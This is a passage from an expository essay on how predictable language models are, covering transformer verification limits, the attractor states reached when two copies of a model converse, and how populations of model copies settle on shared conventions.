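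The 2024 proof used heads that attend only to the highest-scoring tokens, and left open whether ordinary softmax would change the result. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Sälzer and others have since proved undecidability also for softmax transformers with two layers and no position vectors, but the one-layer case remains open.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses* itself studies whether a transformer ever produces a forbidden output on inputs up to a fixed length. A single bad input is easy to confirm by running the model on it, but proving that none exists is hard in the worst case, even with two attention layers of one head each. The problem becomes easier if only the last layer can attend to the whole text and the others see windows of w tokens. With D layers in total, each position's vector before the last layer depends on only

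```
R = 1 + (D − 1)·(w − 1)
```

tokens, or 7 for three layers and windows of four tokens. The cost of an exact check is then exponential in R but not in the length of the text. Designers could choose such an architecture for a model that needs a guarantee, although it might perform worse at its task.

These impossibility results concern methods that always give a correct verdict. The proofs don't rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to confirm a property that holds. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete. Such a method can still be useful if its positive verdicts are reliable. So far, though, there is little work to build on. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few studies of transformers, all on whether small changes to an input alter the output.

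### Are the inputs too contrived to matter?

Nobody would accidentally type the inputs these proofs use, such as a string over an alphabet of 262 code symbols or a long list of tiles. The proofs have no bearing on a model's average behaviour in normal use, because undecidability doesn't prevent sampling. They also don't show how common hard inputs are.

The objection fails for guarantees about every input, because those have to cover contrived inputs too. A spammer trying to get past a filter, for example, searches for such inputs. A rule could exclude strange inputs, but a guarantee about the rest would hold only where someone enforces the rule. The proof might also still be hard to find, because the hardness result in *Checking Leakage Witnesses* holds even when inputs must follow a simple pattern as well as stay below a maximum length.

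A plain request can also make it hard to predict how a long run will end. Suppose a user asks a model with unlimited outside memory to go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. A model that does this correctly will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false. Whether this single run stops has a definite answer, so the question isn't undecidable in the technical sense. But someone who had proved from the weights that the model checks every number correctly would still need number theory to predict whether it ever stops.

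## Two copies of one model in open conversation

When two copies of a language model talk to each other without a task, their conversations tend to end in one of a few ways. They are far more regular than the runs of the computer that Schuurmans and colleagues made from a language model, which required a carefully built prompt and whose runs nobody can predict in general.

A conversation between two copies of one model is the closest a language model comes to an isolated automaton. After the opening instruction, no user or tool adds text, so the same weights produce every new word from the growing transcript. The only randomness is in the sampling of tokens.

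### Claude Opus 4 with itself

The best-known example is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

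The researchers counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each:

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |

Some of the emoji averages are less informative. The spiral emoji appears an average of 15 times per conversation, or about 3,000 times in total, but 2,725 of those uses come from a single conversation.

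When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual stage. A short test would have missed what happens later, as it would have with the neural cellular automata that ran past their training time.

The model also reached the spiritual state in automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In Anthropic's example, the other speaker was an auditor trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, so the 13% doesn't measure how often two copies left to talk freely would drift away from a shared task.

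### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the test on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The opening instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Leading topic | Reported end state |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | |
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
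| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | | exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Opus 4.6 | how performative the exchange is (46%) | exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty about its experiences (50%) | circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic found no spiritual bliss in models from the 4.5 generation onward. On average, Opus 4.1 used 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 used 0.2 and Mythos Preview used 37.

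The models all lose direction. Some pairs start by inventing a small task or question to work on together, but within a few turns they drift away from it and then repeat themselves or try to say goodbye.

### Models from other companies

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between two copies of the same model, for each of seven models. They told both copies that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore. A language model then assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku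 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the state had disappeared by that generation. The two teams used different prompts and probably measured different things. In its 2026 comparison, Anthropic describes the state as long sequences of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and festive emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues could count a quiet exchange about stillness. They also used Sonnet 4.5 itself as the judge. Both studies found that some models drift towards the spiritual and others don't, but their percentages can't be compared.

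Other models settle on different subjects. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post from the AI safety training programme MATS, describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of the same model, run for many models with five different opening prompts each. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures and then keep refining them. When the researcher asked it to talk about climbing, the copies began with ordinary advice, moved on to the best way to explain differences in grading between gyms, and finally sent each other the same two short sentences repeatedly.

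In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested whether a model's end state depends on the topic. Copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They converted each message into 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Conversations of different models began in the same region and then moved apart, each towards a region typical of the model. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected settings ended in similar places.

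One of Ko and Geiping's measurements is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat any value above 1 as separation. But this ratio can't fall below 1. If two models both had endpoints at −1 and 1, the squared distances between them would be 0, 4, 4 and 0, averaging 2, and each model's own spread would be 1. The ratio would be 2 even though the endpoints are identical. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, so most of these values are weak evidence. The repeated runs and the diverging paths are better evidence.

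### What changes the end state

A different partner can change where a conversation goes. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Anthropic had also found that Haiku 4.5 commented on the discussion when it talked to itself, which suggests that the habit comes from the model rather than from one experimental set-up.

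Instructions have less effect than one might expect. The MATS researcher gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt that forbade protocols, frameworks, decision trees and most of its other usual outputs. One conversation began with the feeling of being busy but unsatisfied, and by turn 22 the copies had still built a branching decision procedure. Three runs about climbing, with the same prohibitions, stayed on topic, but the copies analysed a slipping foot as a chain of technical failures.

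In another variation, one copy played a human user. Two copies of Grok started with help on a spreadsheet and ended by exchanging frantic messages in capitals about fantasy football and video games. Two copies of Claude spent many turns saying goodbye. The role changed the subject, but Grok still escalated and Claude still had trouble ending the conversation.

A finished conversation can also influence what a model does next. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in the context and then sent the models harmful requests. The models gave safe answers more often than they did without the conversations, except where nearly all their answers were already safe. The increase was larger after spiritual conversations, but these came mostly from different models than the others did. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may have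 contributed little to the increase.

### A small preference and many turns

Scott Alexander proposes in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that feedback amplifies a slight bias. He compares it to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated images, which usually ends in grotesque caricatures. In a conversation, each copy's reply is slightly more biased than the message it answers, and the other copy then responds to that reply.

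A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong this effect can be. Suppose a theme has a 1% chance of appearing in a reply, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each turn multiplies the odds by 1.2:

```
odds after t turns = (1/99) · 1.2ᵗ
chance             = odds / (1 + odds)
```

| Turns | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the theme | 1% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 28% | 71% | 94% |

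After one turn, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Detecting this reliably would mean comparing roughly 44,000 replies with the tilt to 44,000 without it. After 30 turns, a few conversations would be enough to detect it. Lowering the factor only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.05, cuts the chance after 30 turns to about 4%, so a modest adjustment in training could unintentionally remove an end state from the next version of a model.

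The gradual change in the Opus 4 conversations fits this explanation, and so does the absence of the spiritual stage when the copies could leave after seven turns. But amplification can't explain why at least nine in ten Opus 4 conversations turned to consciousness almost at once. That preference was already strong. Only the later move from philosophy to cosmic unity looks like a small preference that grew. In real conversations, the amplification factor would also vary with the text so far, and none of these studies measured one.

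### Where the preference comes from

Feedback may amplify the character that developers train into a model. Anthropic writes that the spiritual state emerged without intentional training. But training for a curious and warm character could have produced it as a side effect. Ko and Geiping describe a related idea by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that training never fully defines the assistant character, so the model has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training text.

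Anthropic has some direct evidence for Mythos Preview. It used influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to an output, on statements where the model stresses its uncertainty about its experiences. According to the system card, as quoted in *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, the method often pointed to training data about the model's character, especially about uncertainty over its consciousness. The model made these statements when answering questions, not in conversations between copies, but the same uncertainty is the leading topic in half of the Mythos conversations.

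The MATS researcher suspects that the original training text plays a larger role. On this view, a long conversation between copies is so unlike ordinary use that the later training no longer affects how the model behaves, and the model goes back to repeating patterns as it did before it was trained as an assistant. The researcher looked for this in OLMo, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training. After 6,000 steps of training on example answers, every conversation ended up repeating the same two messages word for word. Training on people's preferences between answers made the topics more varied. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four out of five conversations had shrunk to short meditative phrases.

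The verbatim loops fit the idea of a fallback, and Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which a model that kept paraphrasing its own text also ended up alternating between two versions. The meditative phrases fit it less well, because later training shouldn't have changed the end state so much if the models were simply returning to their original text patterns. But with only five conversations per checkpoint, some of the differences could be chance.

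Models from four companies reached a spiritual state, which suggests a common source. That source could be the texts they all learned from, or it could be other models, since Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that developers train some models on the outputs of others. None of this shows that the models enjoy the topics they end up with. As a commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* pointed out, a person may finish a bowl of crisps one at a time without wanting, on reflection, to eat them all.

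### Prediction or description

In all of these studies, the researchers ran the conversations and then described the end states. None of them used weights or activations to predict an end state in advance, and Anthropic called Opus 4's end state unexpected.

Past conversations allow some prediction of later ones. Someone who has read 200 Opus 4 conversations can guess how the next one will go. Ko and Geiping found that the regions where models end up on their own partly predict where a mixed pair will go. *Mapping LLM attractor states* tries to predict DeepSeek V3's end state from the conversation text the model receives. Such forecasts depend on samples from a particular model and can quickly become outdated, as the differences between Claude generations show.

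Work on activations has come closer to the mechanism. Ko and Geiping cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in activation space along which models drift away from their assistant character in long conversations, especially conversations about the model itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) concerns a single model that keeps attending to its own processing. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers found that claims of experience depended on internal features related to deception and role play. This helps explain when such claims appear, but neither finding is enough to predict which theme two copies will reach after 30 turns.

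Lopez-Sola and colleagues write that the dynamics between models "cannot be understood from their weights", but they cite this claim without testing it. Without outside input, a conversation between two copies depends only on their weights, the opening prompt and chance, so the probabilities of the end states are fixed before it starts. The practical difficulty is reading the weights accurately enough. In the toy example, someone who misread a factor of 1.2 as 1.1 would predict a 15% chance of the theme after 30 turns, when the true figure is 71%. Ten conversations would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

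## Populations of copies that settle on a convention

Researchers have so far only described the end states of open conversations between two copies of a model. Larger groups of copies are easier to predict when they face a much narrower question, such as which of two letters to say. In several cases, the answers of a single copy were enough to predict the outcome.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group without a leader comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50.

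All agents in a population are instances of the same model. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and the agent's last five games, with both players' choices and the points. Agents are told to maximise their own score, but not that they belong to a larger group or that their partners change. An agent has no past games at the start, so its first choice is a guess.

The main experiments used 24 agents, ten letters as names and four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (each with 70 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most early games failed. Then one letter became more common than the others, and the whole population was using it by round 15, except with Llama 2, which took longer. One round is enough games for every agent to play at least once on average. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also settled on one letter in a similar number of rounds.

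Agreement in this game doesn't always come from interaction. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the game with more models, and six of them had a convention by the 50th game, the earliest point at which its test could detect one. In the five cases with a saved record, each of the first twenty games was a match on the first name in the list. These copies had the same default, so they agreed before they could learn anything from each other. Flint Ashery and colleagues had ruled out this default by shuffling the list for every agent in every game. But when they offered the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents preferred "A" from the start, and the populations settled on it.

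### A preference that single agents don't show

With only two letters, Q and M, none of the four models had a first choice that differed detectably from a coin flip. Their populations still favoured M:

| Model | Single agents that choose M first | Populations that settle on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

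The result for Claude is weak evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the other three results.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found the source of the preference by giving Llama 3.1 every likely history of the first few games and recording its next choice. Some of the results are:

| Earlier games (own choice, partner's choice) | Chance of M next |
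|---|---|
| none | 50.8% |
| (Q, M) | 95.1% |
| (M, Q) | 0.5% |
| (Q, M), then (M, Q) | 54.9% |
| (M, Q), then (Q, M) | 84.8% |

After one failed game, an agent almost always switches to its partner's letter, whichever that is. After two failures, it no longer treats the letters alike. The last two histories are the same except that Q and M are swapped, so a model that treated the letters alike would choose M 45.1% of the time in the last row, not 84.8%. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance of M is 48.7% in the second game and 56.3% in the third. Agents then meet M more often in successful games, which makes them use it more.

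A test of single agents without a history would have found no preference, and a test that stopped at the second game would have found a preference for Q. The effect does not depend on training the model as an assistant. When the researchers repeated the measurement on the version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings as names, the preference for one string rose from 50.6% in the first game to 63.0% in the second.

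### How many dissenters overturn a convention

Next, the researchers started populations in which everyone remembered only one letter and added agents that always played the other one. The smallest committed minority that converted the rest varied widely:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
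| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that a Llama 3.1 population that fully agrees on Q abandons it without outside pressure, so Q isn't an attractor for this model, though M is. The Llama 3 figures are less certain than the others because they come from only three runs with a memory of three games, and a shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn. Most of the thresholds also depend on a 30-round limit, and a smaller minority might succeed given more time.

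In a comparable experiment with people, a minority had to make up about 25% of the group to change its convention. No single threshold seems to hold for language models in general. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, a 20% minority was enough with two models, five models required 30% or more, and no minority of any tested size succeeded with another two.

### Predicting a group from one number

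De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a simpler game whose outcome they could calculate. Each of N agents has one of two opinions, labelled with meaningless letters such as k and z. At each step, a program picks one agent and shows it a list of all the others with their opinions, and the agent replies with the opinion it supports. Agents have no memory, and the program randomly swaps the two letters throughout the game so that a slight bias towards either letter cancels out.

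Count one opinion as +1 and the other as −1, and write m for the average. If 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, m is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. The researchers measured how often a single agent chose the first opinion at different values of m. For nine of ten models, the answers roughly followed one curve:

```
P(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh(β·m))
```

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and its value differs between models. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and chooses at random, and at a very high β it always joins the majority. With β = 1.5 and m = 0.2, the agent chooses the majority opinion 65% of the time.

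An agent that replies +1 with probability P and −1 otherwise has an average reply of 2P − 1, which is tanh(βm). The group therefore stops changing, on average, when

```
m = tanh(β·m)
```

To see where this leads, start with a slight majority of m = 0.1 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, as if all agents replied at once:

| β | Start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
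| 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.149 | 0.582 | 0.853 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0 |

For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a slight majority grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. It also fades when β is exactly 1, but very slowly. A group with β of 1 or less therefore only fluctuates randomly around an even split.

Even at β = 1.5, the group doesn't fully agree. An average of 0.86 means that 93% of the agents are on one side, which leaves three or four dissenters in a group of 50. The group reaches full agreement only if the remaining dissenters all happen to switch at the same time. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that this happens quickly if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that value, the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

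### Majority force in different models and group sizes

For most models, β falls once the group is large enough, while the β that full agreement requires keeps rising. The two meet at a critical size, beyond which a group is unlikely to agree in any reasonable time:

| Model | Critical size | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
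| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not reached |

Simulations of whole groups matched this. In 20 simulations with 50 agents, groups of GPT-4 Turbo and groups of Claude 3 Opus reached agreement every time. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which follow the majority only weakly, never did. Llama 3 groups leaned strongly to one side without fully agreeing, as expected of a group above its critical size. When the researchers let a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split after every failure to agree, it kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree, and a subgroup of 25 agents did so quickly.

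These models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested newer ones and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even slight majorities at every size he tried. For DeepSeek's chat model, β stayed at about 1.9 however long the list was. Itkin concludes that none of the three has a critical size, but he checks only whether β stays above 1. By De Marzo and colleagues' stricter criterion, a β of 1.9 is enough for full agreement only up to about 45 agents.

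Why β falls is not settled. An inability to count can't be the whole reason. When De Marzo and colleagues simply asked for the more frequent letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right for 80% of nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, yet its agents couldn't follow a majority in groups as small as 20. Itkin added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, and β no longer fell as the list grew. The models may be able to count the opinions but not do so accurately unless the prompt asks for a count or supplies one. (The extra sentence also made the prompt longer, which Itkin didn't control for separately.)

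The researchers did not read any weights in either study. To predict the behaviour of a group of 1,000, they needed only the equation and one agent's replies to lists of 999 opinions. This works because the average m can stand in for the individual opinions, much as a coarse-grained automaton replaces blocks of cells with single symbols, although the rule for m holds only on average.

The curve also depends on the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the same request, and two of the wordings produced a very different curve for Llama 3. When they named the opinions "yes" and "no", the models were so biased towards "yes" that the formula no longer fitted.

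### Agents in different roles and positions

The equation assumes that all agents respond alike. Suppose that half of them have instructions that make them follow the majority strongly, with β = 3, while the other half ignore it, with β = 0. The average β is 1.5, but the group now settles where

```
m = ½ · tanh(3m)
```

The solution is 0.43, half the value that the average β would give. A prediction for mixed roles therefore needs a curve for each role and the number of agents in that role.

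A committed minority is an extreme case of mixed roles. If a fraction c of the agents always reply +1, the equation becomes m = c + (1 − c)·tanh(βm). With β = 1.5, a group that had settled on −1 keeps that convention only while c is below about 9%. With β = 3, the limit is about 24%. In this simple model, overturning a convention takes more dissenters when agents follow the majority more strongly.

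In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents played a description game together. Consensus was 8% stronger when one participant in eight was an agent than among people alone. With a more even mixture, neither side fully adapted to the other and consensus weakened. When most participants were agents, the people adopted the agents' way of speaking.

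Agents with identical instructions can behave differently because of their positions in a network. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. When 2 of 10 followed accounts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same proportion, an agent shared it 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post.

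A single curve that depends only on the proportion misses this difference, which can cause large errors. In one type of network, most agents had three to five contacts and a few had over a hundred. A post needed between 6 and 15% of the agents to share it at the start to reach half of the population. A curve averaged over all the numbers of contacts predicted that the post would spread even if almost no agents shared it at the start, because the average gave too much weight to the few well-connected agents, who are easier to persuade.

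Baumann and Starnini then used the full measurements, with a separate curve for each number of contacts. An agent decides again whenever another of its contacts shares the post, so its chances add up over several decisions. With invented chances of 10%, 30% and 50% at one, two and three sharers, it will have shared the post by the third with probability

```
1 − 0.9 · 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.685
```

With these probabilities, a standard theory of spreading on networks closely predicted how far each post spread and how many initial sharers it needed, though two of the four spread slightly earlier than predicted.

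Itkin explains in general terms when one average agent can represent a population. If all agents react to the same population-wide number, such as an inflation rate, the prediction error shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so a population a hundred times larger has a tenth of the error. If agents instead react to something that only their own community sees, adding more agents to the same communities doesn't remove the error.

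### Agents that remember

De Marzo and colleagues' agents have no memory, so one curve describes them completely. In the naming game, an agent's choice depends on its history, and the prediction needs a table. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured such a table for the game with two words. Each remembered game has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five games can be in

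```
1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365
```

states. For each state, the researchers recorded the model's probability of saying each word. They could then simulate thousands of agents without running the model again, and spot checks against real model runs agreed closely.

A complete table of a model's answers can be used to predict what a large population of its copies will do in the long run, because the outcome depends on the share of agents in each state and the random choices average out. This wasn't possible with the table of 2,027 answers that turned Gemini into a universal computer, which didn't reveal how a run would end. Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for how the shares change and calculated which states the population can settle in. Given the words "White" and "African", 63% of small GPT-4o populations settled on "African", as did all sufficiently large ones. The number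 of agents needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A larger population can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable in large Llama populations according to the equation, and these populations did fail to agree.

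Such a table soon becomes too large to measure. With ten names instead of two, each remembered game has 100 possible outcomes, and a memory of five games has about ten billion states. With two names, a memory of 20 games has about 1.5 trillion. A shortcut may exist where old events matter little. When Itkin measured what affects a DeepSeek agent's attitude, past interactions together had 47% as much influence as the current one, and almost all of that influence came from the last few.

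### Tools and changing tasks

In all of these experiments, the agents answer the same question throughout and have no tools. Even a change of topic can alter the response. In Baumann and Starnini's networks, when one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time if it was about gun rights, but at most 23% of the time for each of the other three posts. On a long project, the question changes at every step, and search results and program output add text that nobody could have included in the measurements. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case far outside these controlled games, in which OpenAI's agents collaborated over several days through a shared message board.

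Researchers could still measure responses in such a setting, but only for situations they thought of in advance. A response curve for one question is therefore no evidence of how the same agents will behave on another.

### What copies have in common

All agents in these populations have the same weights, so a response measured in one agent applies to all of them. Different models have to be measured separately. Single agents of four models had nearly the same initial tendency to choose "her" or "his", but in Flint and colleagues' simulations, populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

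The copies respond the same way to the same context, but their contexts differ. A Llama 3.1 agent whose only game so far was a match on M chooses M again 99.0% of the time, while a copy whose only game was a match on Q chooses M 0.3% of the time. Errors also depend on context. Every copy of the Python model with the bracket circuit will misjudge a nested list if the list is long enough, but a copy working on a short list may close it correctly.

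Copies in similar contexts tend to make the same mistakes. The available measurements compare different models rather than copies, but even these often err in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer or architecture. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

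Copies of one model should be at least as closely correlated. If they have identical contexts and always take the most probable token, they give identical answers, and a vote adds nothing. If they choose tokens at random, a vote removes the randomness but keeps the shared preference. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among 101 copies is right only about 2% of the time. Asking one copy the question 101 times would show the same preference, so an evaluator can find this error without assembling a group.

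Agreement within a group of agents is weak evidence that the answer is right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, using one agent per participant, each starting from that person's answer. Many of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. Even in a comparison of 45 groups with similar participation, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people, by 34 percentage points in the model's chat mode and 44 in its reasoning mode. Reaching consensus did not reliably indicate that a group was right.
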